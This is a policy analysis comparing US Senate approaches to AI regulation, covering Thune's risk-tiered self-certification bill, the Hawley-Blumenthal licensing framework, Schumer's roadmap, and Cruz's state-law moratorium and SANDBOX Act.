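# John Thune's approach to AI legislation compared with those of Hawley, Blumenthal, Cruz and Schumer

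## Thune's 2023 bill: risk tiers and self-certification

In November 2023 John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a US Senate bill that sorted AI systems by risk and let companies certify their own compliance. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead wanted a federal licence for advanced AI, Chuck Schumer drew up a roadmap for Congress, and Ted Cruz later tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Thune has been Senate majority leader since January 2025, and by late 2026 he was negotiating a new bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

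Thune entered the Senate in 2005 and served as Republican whip, the party's second-ranking Senate post, before becoming leader, according to Xinhua's *John Thune reelected U.S. Senate Republican leader following midterm losses* (2026). He had also chaired the Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over much of AI policy. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reported that he would have chaired it again had he not become leader. Republicans lost the Senate in the November 2026 midterms but kept Thune as their leader, and he becomes minority leader in January 2027.

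A Senate bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, it goes onto the Senate's calendar. It can sit there indefinitely, because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor and most need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The House must then pass the same text and the president sign it. A bill that hasn't become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one.

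### Which systems the bill covers

Thune's office circulated a draft in the summer of 2023. Under that draft, companies in both risk tiers would have certified their own systems, according to Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023). The bill Thune introduced on 15 November, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), required self-certification only in the upper tier. It had five cosponsors from the Commerce Committee that day, three of them Democrats. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2023), in *Bipartisan group of Senators introduce new AI transparency legislation*, thought it one of the first bills with legislative text for regulating AI testing and use across industries.

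The committee rewrote the bill in 2024. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), contains the original text followed by the replacement.

The lower tier covers high-impact systems, which the 2023 version defines as those "specifically developed with the intended purpose of making decisions" that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The committee changed the test from what a system was developed for to what it is deployed for, and added government services to the list.

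Critical-impact systems, which carry the heavier duties, are those "used or intended to be used" for decisions in three fields: collecting people's biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, and criminal justice. The 2024 version narrowed infrastructure to six kinds, including energy, communications and water, but extended the definition to systems that merely "facilitate" a human decision.

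To qualify, a use in one of these fields must also threaten safety or constitutional rights, which is judged largely by whether it poses a "significant risk". The 2023 version defined that as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration risk. Read literally, this would exclude an unlikely catastrophe. The committee replaced the "and" with an "or", so that severe harm could qualify without being probable.

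Most duties would fall on the deployer, the company that uses or operates a system for itself or for others. A developer that only supplies the underlying model would have to give the deployer the information it needs to comply. Internet platforms would also have to tell users when they were seeing content produced by generative AI. The 2023 version applied this rule to large public-facing sites and apps, but the 2024 version limited it to platforms that mainly host users' own content, such as social networks.

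### From transparency report to certificate

The deployer of a high-impact system must send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards, and update it if the system's purpose or the type of data it processes changes materially. In the 2023 version, the report had to include the tests the company had run before deployment. The 2024 version requires more detail about process, namely how the company maps, measures and manages risk and what resources it puts into doing so. A company that fails to file gets 15 days' notice before Commerce can penalise it.

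Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, would research ways to label AI-generated content and detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems. It would also advise federal agencies on overseeing high-impact systems. Under the 2023 version, an agency could refuse that advice in writing. Under the 2024 version, 14 named departments would have to write their own oversight plans. *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, an analysis from the free-market think tank R Street, pointed out that NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and that NIST has no power to enforce it. The bill was based on that framework and made the Commerce Department responsible for enforcement.

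The deployer of a critical-impact system must carry out a risk assessment at least 30 days before release and update it at least every two years. The deployer must send Commerce a report within 90 days of completing the assessment. Commerce may ask for more information, but it "may not prohibit" the release based on the information it receives.

Certification comes on top of this, and takes longer to arrive:

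1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce appoints an advisory committee of up to 15 people from AI companies, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere.
2. Within a year, Commerce draws up a three-year plan for certification, which has to consider whether standards are necessary at all or would duplicate international ones. (The press release, the Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), describes a five-year plan. Both versions of the text say three.)
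3. Once Congress and the advisory committee have the plan, Commerce can issue standards for testing and evaluating critical-impact systems, after a period of public comment. A standard normally takes effect between 180 days and a year after Commerce issues it.
4. The deployer certifies to Commerce that its system meets the standards that apply.

This last step is self-certification, in which the company responsible for a system declares that the system complies, without an official's prior approval. If Commerce used the full year for its plan, no certificate would ordinarily be due until at least 18 months after enactment. Commerce could also temporarily exempt systems that offered equal safety by other means.

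A company may not issue a certificate that it would have known, with reasonable care, to be materially false or misleading. A company that discovers a failure must tell Commerce, fix the problem and report on it within ten days. If Commerce finds the remedy insufficient, it can impose a fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction at issue, whichever is greater. (The 2024 version uses the value of the AI product instead.) Commerce can ban the company from deploying the system if the violation is intentional. The Attorney General can also sue to stop a breach of the certification rules.

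### Thune's case for a light touch

Thune argued mainly from the history of the internet. In a floor speech on 28 November 2023, he credited the internet's growth in large part to the government's decision not to regulate it heavily, and asked for the same restraint with AI (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). He added that falling behind China could put the country at a serious disadvantage in national security. He did not discuss what light regulation of the internet had failed to prevent, an omission that an opponent would challenge.

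His second argument was that a law would last longer than an executive order. President Biden had just issued a broad order on AI, and Thune warned that the next administration might well reverse it, leaving companies unable to plan. President Trump did revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Thune's spokesman told Axios that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks with the federal government than licensing, the rival idea of 2023. "There are mechanisms in there, in addition to self-certification," Thune said of the bill in Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill*, and he thought those mechanisms created safeguards without being heavy-handed. In his column *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the bill the right place for Congress to start. He was still urging a "light touch" in September 2026, according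 to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026).

### Would companies grade themselves?

Under the draft, the company with the most to gain from releasing a system would also decide whether that system passes. Axios noted in 2023 that the draft relied on companies' own testing even for the riskiest applications, though it gave the Commerce Department real means of enforcement.

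Supporters can reply that the company certifies its own compliance but does not set the standards. Commerce issues those in public, and a false certificate exposes the company to penalties. Self-certification also has a precedent in car safety law, under which American carmakers have certified their own vehicles against federal standards since the 1960s. No official approves a new model before it goes on sale; the regulator tests cars afterwards and can order recalls. S. 3312 appears to borrow quite closely from that law. Both require standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and are "stated in objective terms", and both forbid a certificate that reasonable care would have shown to be false.

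The comparison with car regulation fits the bill's wording better than its system of standards and enforcement. Car regulators have crash tests that give measurable results. Commerce would have had to develop the equivalent for AI, and the bill barred it from enforcing any certification requirement until it had issued the relevant standard. Car regulators also check for compliance, whereas the 2023 version let Commerce act "upon learning" of a failure but gave it no express power to look for one. The committee fixed this in 2024 by adding a power to investigate and requiring the certification plan to include a way of determining compliance. Even so, nothing in the bill would oblige a deployer to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, and a company could argue that this protects its internal test results.

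It is hard to judge how severe the fines would be. A $300,000 fine would be negligible for a large AI company. A fine of twice the value of a leading AI product could be enormous, but the text includes no method for calculating it.

Outside testing would address the objection more directly, and the committee also had a bill on that. The VET AI Act, from Thune's cosponsor John Hickenlooper, would have had NIST write guidelines for independent evaluators who check a company's claims about its model. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) explains that those guidelines were voluntary. A company under S. 3312 could therefore have chosen whether to hire such an evaluator.

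Other critics thought Thune's bill already did too much. R Street preferred it to licensing but worried that an aggressive Commerce Department could turn certification into a de facto licence by adding requirements and threatening fines. It also quoted an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, who said the bill was "jumping the gun" by setting standards before anyone understood what different sectors needed. R Street also noted that the bill had no preemption clause to override state AI laws, so companies would have had to comply with both.

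### A frontier model and a biological weapon

Under S. 3312, a company about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) would probably have no obligations to the Commerce Department, even if the company's own tests suggested the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The model is not a high-impact system, because nobody developed or deployed it specifically to decide who gets a loan or a job. It is a critical-impact system only if someone uses it, or the company intends it, for biometrics, infrastructure or criminal justice. The bill requires significant risk in addition to a listed use, so a model with dangerous knowledge but no listed use does not qualify. Under the 2023 version, a large company would still have had to tell visitors to its chatbot site that AI was generating the text. The 2024 version seems to drop this requirement,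 since a chatbot is not a forum for users' content.

Customers' use of a general-purpose model could still bring it under the bill, for reasons unrelated to biology. The critical-impact definition depends on how people actually use a system, whatever its developer intended. If police used the developer's own service to help decide whom to charge, the developer could count as the deployer of a critical-impact system. If a power company built the model into its control software, the power company would be the deployer, and the developer would have to tell it about the model's known capabilities and risks.

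If the company did land in the upper tier this way, it would have to complete its risk assessment 30 days before release. The assessment should include the biological finding, since it covers the system's capabilities. But the company would have 90 days to report, so it could send the assessment to Commerce as late as 60 days after release. The text only requires the company to have performed the assessment 30 days before release, although R Street describes Commerce as receiving it by then. Commerce could then ask questions, but it could not block the release based on the answers.

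A certification standard might change the outcome. If Commerce had issued one on biological misuse and the model failed it, the company could not honestly certify compliance, and the Attorney General could ask a court to step in. But the bill sets no deadline for certification, so the company would not have to file before release. It also does not direct Commerce to write a standard on biology for this tier, which focuses on infrastructure, policing and biometrics.

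Thune told the Senate that this part of the bill responded to the "recent leap in capabilities of foundation models", the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. In the same sentence he limited it to applications making complex decisions in high-risk sectors, which is closer to what the text covers. The 2023 version mentioned a "critical-impact foundation model" once, without defining it, and the committee removed the phrase. This choice was defensible for the harms the sponsors had in view, such as those from AI systems that set credit ratings, which Klobuchar discussed with Politico. But it leaves the most capable models largely untouched until someone puts them to a listed use.

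### What became of the bill

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 by voice vote on 31 July 2024, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). The committee approved ten AI bills that day, just before the August recess of an election year, and the law firm Mintz thought none of them was likely to pass. Mintz also wrote that only one of the ten, on intimate deepfakes, would change substantive law. That understates the effect of S. 3312, which included mandatory reports and fines.

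Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, accused it in his opening statement of following Europe into heavy-handed regulation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). He also accused large AI companies of seeking rules that would shield them from competition. He did not name Thune's bill in the statement. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that he said he would oppose the AI bills on the floor unless their sponsors amended them.

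In a statement that day, Thune asked Schumer, who controlled the floor schedule as majority leader, to bring the bill to the floor "as soon as possible" (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Schumer did not do so. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, formally reported the bill on 18 December, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists its placement on the calendar that day as the last action. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Thune became majority leader and took control of the floor schedule. Kight reported that, as of 23 September 2026, Thune and Klobuchar had reworked their bill but not yet reintroduced it.

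## The alternatives of 2023 and 2024: a licence and a roadmap

In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a federal licence to develop the most capable AI models, which Thune's bill largely left unregulated. Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, was holding private forums on AI for the whole Senate. These led to a roadmap in May 2024 that proposed a large budget and few rules.

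### What Hawley and Blumenthal proposed

Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held three hearings on AI legislation between May and September 2023. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a new agency to license AI, an idea that met with support and scepticism in the Senate, according to The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance*. The two senators released their framework, a one-page outline rather than a bill, a few days before the third hearing.

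The outline published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and the harm they caused. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules.

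The outline also relied on lawsuits. The oversight body could act against a company whose model invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm, and victims could sue the company themselves. The senators suggested that state attorneys general might share the enforcement power. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over users' content, does not protect AI companies, and they had already introduced a separate bill on that point. Hawley said at the July hearing that Americans' rights "don't mean anything" if people can't get into court to enforce them (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

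The outline didn't settle what the licence would permit. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked at the September hearing whether a company would need it to train a model, to sell one or to use one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it should mostly be a licence to deploy (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). He compared it to aviation, where Boeing cannot sell a new plane to an airline until the regulator has certified it as safe. A developer might also have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended. Smith's version is stricter than the outline, which requires a company to have a testing programme to get a licence but does not expressly require its models to pass the tests.

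### Why ask permission first?

At the Senate Judiciary Committee's July hearing, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the most concrete argument for checking models before release. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study how AI could be misused in biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't get from textbooks or a search engine, and the study found that AI tools could already supply some of that expertise, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would supply the rest within two or three years. He therefore wanted new models to pass safety tests before companies could release them to the public, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government.

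Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for licences outright. He estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation at the hearing.

This argument is strongest where a harm cannot be undone. Self-certification works for carmakers partly because they can recall an unsafe car, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An official's approval, however, is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Amodei warned that without better ways to measure the danger, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Blumenthal had noticed that one company used graduate students for the biological testing that Anthropic gave to specialists, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei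 agreed that testers should meet a very high standard of expertise, but thought it more important that regulators could revise the tests as they learned.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications were "half measures" that companies turn into box-ticking. He wanted bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition, and liability for badly designed systems. His criticism applies more strongly to Thune's bill, which included certification but gave victims no right to sue.

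### Large firms and open models

Opponents of licensing argued that it would protect the companies it was meant to regulate. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, said it was no surprise that the heads of big companies favoured regulation, because "they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators", according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). Smith, whose company would have had little trouble getting a licence, also accepted that the rules must not be so strict that only a few big companies could meet them.

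Hawley shared the fear behind this objection. In July he said that a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI was "the true nightmare". He was also more guarded about licensing than his own framework suggests, telling Communications Daily that it could be "sensible" if it opened a company's operations to view. Blumenthal answered the objection by confining the licence to high-risk AI. He also conceded that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and offered private lawsuits as a check.

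Lawsuits may help against a captive agency, but they don't reduce the cost of a licence. The outline had no exemption for small developers, whereas Axios reported that Thune's draft from the summer of 2023 exempted some smaller platforms. A better defence of the licence is that few small firms could build such a model, since Bengio put the cost of training one at about $100 million.

That reply depends on where Congress draws the line. Smith imagined an academic's open model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create a new virus. A rule written for models like GPT-4 could miss it, and a rule broad enough to cover it would also cover many harmless projects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define its terms before anyone could license AI developers properly. Neither senator proposed a threshold in the outline.

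Open models, which anyone can download and modify, posed a harder problem. Bengio had supported open source throughout his career, but he now wanted governments to stop companies from openly releasing more large models, since a bad actor can adapt one cheaply. Blumenthal called open source an "extraordinary resource". He also noted that people had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent, and he and Hawley had written to Meta about the release of its LLaMA model. They seem to have thought some burden on open models was justified.

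Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, replied that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a USB drive, and that people who can't build models in the United States will build them elsewhere. Rubio made a similar point about companies using AI in China and India. Nvidia had a commercial interest in light rules, but the point about copying is sound. Blumenthal answered that other countries had followed American standards in civil aviation. The framework also included export controls, which might slow the spread of a model that a company keeps on its own servers but would do little about one already online.

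Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but none passed. R Street thought the number of competing AI proposals, and the extreme regulation in many of them, would make a broad law harder to pass. Industry support also faded. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that Altman and Smith urged senators in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach. It is a little odd that they dropped licensing so readily if they had backed it in 2023 mainly to keep out rivals, although by then Washington had also become much less interested in regulating AI. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill centred on testing advanced models before deployment.

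### Schumer's forums

Schumer was already working with two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, when he presented his SAFE Innovation framework in June 2023. The framework set out five aims for AI policy: security, accountability, protecting democratic foundations, explainability (being able to show why a system gave an answer) and innovation.

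The group held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 instead of ordinary committee hearings. More than 150 people from industry, academia and civil society took part, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that senators also received off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted to AI.

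The opening forum, on 13 September, drew criticism from both parties. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to its being held behind closed doors. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the forum to tackling alcohol problems by meeting beer distributors. Rounds replied that it was meant to gather as much information as possible from business. Schumer thought the most important result was that everyone present agreed government had to regulate in some form, a position compatible with both a federal licence and Thune's self-certification.

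Schumer hinted at his own preference at one forum, where he said that a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, seemed to fit AI "decently well". The libertarian magazine Reason welcomed this as an alternative to licensing. Under such a duty, a company could release a model without permission, but might have to defend its precautions in court afterwards.

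### What the roadmap asked for

The working group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most definite proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) lists the Energy and Commerce departments, the National Science Foundation and NASA among the intended recipients. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, and The Hill described it as a target for 2026. The senators also backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to shared computing power and data.

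Most of the other recommendations, more than 80 in all, were requests to Senate committees. The senators wanted a comprehensive data privacy law, protection against discriminatory uses of AI, transparency requirements and help for workers (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024, *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*). Schumer then called in the committee chairs and urged them to approve legislation, including measures on bias and deepfakes (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*).

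After nine forums, Schumer's group sent the questions that divided Thune from Hawley and Blumenthal back to the committees, without choosing between licensing and self-certification. Its roadmap asked the committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and whether developers needed clearer rules on liability.

Critics thought the roadmap favoured industry and lacked rules. The Hill found it light on calls for specific regulation. Some of the praise supported their case. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, said that many of the recommendations matched its own (Richards, 2024). IBM's chief executive also commended the roadmap, and an IBM policy executive had earlier called Thune's bill "the most comprehensive piece of legislation" available. Business approval doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Privacy and discrimination laws would have imposed real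 duties on companies, but the roadmap left others to write those duties, although it did specify an amount of spending.

Schumer presented the roadmap as the alternative to inaction. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said Congress could have watched "from the sidelines" but had instead made a bipartisan effort to both enhance and regulate AI. This defence is reasonable, since most bills in the Senate need 60 votes and a detailed plan from one party would probably have failed. It is weaker when applied to what happened next, because Schumer did not bring even Thune's bipartisan bill to a vote.

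### Thune's view of his rivals

A week after the first forum, Thune told Politico that his bill would differ from the "more heavy-handed regulatory approaches" he suspected Schumer and others would suggest. Schumer's spokesperson replied that the majority leader did not see AI as a partisan issue. Thune's prediction proved wrong, since the roadmap imposed fewer obligations on companies than his own bill.

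He also seemed to dislike the process. In November 2023 he told the Senate that legislation of this size called for "the deliberation of the committee process", according to the Office of Senator John Thune. He didn't mention the forums, but the contrast with them was plain. On licensing, MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI* attributed the argument about bottlenecks, which Thune's spokesman had made in the summer, to both Thune and Klobuchar.

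The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Who decides that a system is safe | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune's bill | The deployer, against Commerce Department standards | Once a standard applies; no official approval before release | Fines, and a ban on deployment for intentional violations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | An independent oversight body, through licences and audits | Probably before release, though the outline leaves this unclear | Action by the oversight body and lawsuits by victims; no fines specified |
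| Schumer's roadmap | Left to committees | Left to committees | None of its own |

### The biological weapon case again

Suppose again that a company is about to release a frontier model, and the company's tests suggest the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, the company would need a licence because it is a frontier model, whether or not anyone planned to use it in policing or a power station. The company would have to run a testing programme, and the oversight body could audit the company.

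The next step would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If it followed Smith's aviation approach, the regulator would examine this particular model and could block its release. If it followed the outline literally, a company with a satisfactory testing programme might already hold its licence and decide for itself whether to release the model. The company might not have to report the test result either, because a worrying result is not clearly an "adverse incident". Blumenthal probably wanted such findings reported, since he had complained in July that a company could discover something alarming and keep it to itself.

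If the company went ahead and someone used the model in an attack, victims could sue, and the company could not rely on Section 230. The risk of being sued might make it delay the release. But the damages from a serious attack could exceed what the company could pay, so the power to refuse a licence matters more here than the right to sue.

Schumer's roadmap would not have stopped the release. The roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and hold back any that fell short of industry standards, but this was only advice. A committee might later have turned it into a legal requirement. Until then, the company could have read its own test results, told no one and released the model.

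## 2025: Cruz's moratorium and SANDBOX Act, and the Republican split

By 2025 Congress had passed neither Thune's bill nor a licensing law, and states were writing their own AI rules. Ted Cruz, who became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee that January, wanted to stop states from enforcing those rules. His attempt split the Republicans, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In September he also proposed exempting companies from some federal rules, while Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of the largest models.

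### A state AI ban in a budget bill

The moratorium began in the House, where the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems on 13 May 2025, as Maria Cantwell explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The ban was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed later that month. Hawley was already calling it "terrible policy" and promising to do everything he could to remove it, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

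Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule requires every provision of such a bill to bear directly on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision qualifies. The House's outright ban would probably have failed that test, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal money. A state that wanted funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The bill added $500 million to the programme.

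Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text as covering the whole $42.45 billion. Democrats on the Commerce Committee read it the same way. A state could give up its share of the $500 million fairly easily, but few could afford to lose their share of the rest. The parliamentarian cleared the provision, reopened her review and then ruled that the condition could apply only to the new money, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported.

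That ruling made the moratorium much weaker, because a state could now keep its AI laws at little cost. Cruz used this to defend the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* called the $500 million programme "optional" and said participating states could keep laws that treat all technologies alike, including privacy and child safety laws. Supporters now called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).

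### The deal with Blackburn

Many Republicans still objected. Most of the party's governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter to Congress opposing the provision, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI rules, and some worried about the internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

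Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important of these opponents. Her state's ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to imitate a performer's voice, and the moratorium threatened it. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and bind only states that took some of the new $500 million. States could still enforce general laws on matters such as child online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

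However, the exemption protected a law only if that law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company could probably have used those words to challenge a child safety law in court.

On the Sunday, Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the changes, according to News From The States' *Changes made AI moratorium amid bills vote rama*. By Monday night she had withdrawn her support. In a statement to MeriTalk, quoted in *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she warned that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the provision.

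Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, Cruz told the Senate that the deal would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him.

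Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported it. Blackburn asked for a roll call. With the five-year version withdrawn, senators voted 99 to 1 to delete the ten-year one, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The House accepted the Senate's bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

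### What Thune did

A week before the vote, Thune predicted that "some version" of the moratorium would stay in the bill. Axios' *Exclusive: Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) described him as a supporter, and he again argued against "a heavy hand of government". He was much less sure about the moratorium's ten-year length. Asked how Congress could know what would work a decade later, he replied, "I don't think you can." Asked whether the ban could restrict states for that long, he said everybody was trying to answer that question.

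As majority leader, Thune arranged the votes. According to the Congressional Record, he asked for unanimous consent to a list that put the Blackburn–Cruz compromise first and Blackburn's amendment to delete the moratorium second. This gave both sides a chance to win. He had little choice, because senators may offer almost unlimited amendments to a reconciliation bill.

Passing the budget bill was also more urgent for Thune that night, and a long fight over AI could have endangered it. Two Republicans already opposed the bill, so party leaders could lose only one more, according to The Washington Times (2025). Half an hour before the AI debate, Thune was walking to his office with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, still negotiating over the bill's cuts to food aid. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded that the bill passed just after noon, 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

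Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Blumenthal and Schumer all voted to remove the moratorium. Hawley had opposed it since May. Thune's vote is weaker evidence of his views on preemption, because even Cruz had given up on the provision by then. The interview a week earlier is better evidence, and it suggests that Thune shared Cruz's aim but wasn't prepared to risk the budget bill for it.

The moratorium would have suspended state laws without creating federal rules, whereas Thune's own bill, S. 3312, would have added federal rules and left state laws in force. Thune told Axios he hoped that "at some point" Congress would legislate on AI.

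### Should federal law override the states?

Supporters of preemption argued that companies sell the same model everywhere and can't build a different one for each state. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters also feared that conflicting rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

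Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a more careful version of the argument in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. He said state privacy laws had become "manageable" because they shared many concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would also converge. He pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, some of which dealt with national security. That number overstates the problem, since most state bills never become law, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in fewer rules. But it is reasonable to want a single federal rule for dangers that cross state lines, such as weapons built with the help of a model.

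Opponents replied that Congress had no rule to replace the state laws. Blackburn told the Senate that it had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI impersonation, while the states had acted. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son, wrote that a moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with impunity.

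Later that year the California Attorney General (2025) told Thune and other leaders that state rules had not held back the industry, since California was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This shows that companies can operate with one state actively regulating AI, but not how they would cope with conflicting rules from many states.

Much of the dispute was about whether Congress should pass federal rules before blocking state ones. Blackburn was willing to accept preemption once Congress had passed a privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she was sponsoring with Blumenthal, Thune and Schumer. Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican from Schumer's working group, thought AI would need a consistent national policy in the long run, but admitted that getting anything through Congress in a reasonable time had become extremely difficult. That difficulty is a good reason not to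 suspend state laws first, because companies that no longer had to obey them would have little reason to press Congress for federal rules.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced his next proposal, the SANDBOX Act, on 10 September 2025. It would create a federal regulatory sandbox, in which a company can operate for a time with specified rules waived or changed. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run it.

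The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let a company apply for relief from any federal agency's rules or guidance, including rules that Congress had ordered the agency to write. The company would have to be subject to federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States or plan to set one up. It could not apply for relief from a statute, and the bill would not waive state laws.

An application would go through these steps:

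1. The company lists the rules it wants waived, describes the foreseeable risks and explains how it would reduce them and why the benefits are greater.
2. Within 14 days, the director sends the application to each agency responsible for one of those rules.
3. The agency has 90 days to decide, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director may presume that it does not object.
4. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who can approve the waiver on finding that the company has sufficiently addressed the agency's concerns.
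5. The company signs an agreement with the director and the agency before the waiver takes effect.

The director could also apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask. If an agency refused, the director would write a reply to its objections and then decide whether that reply was good enough. Other companies could apply to use the resulting waiver.

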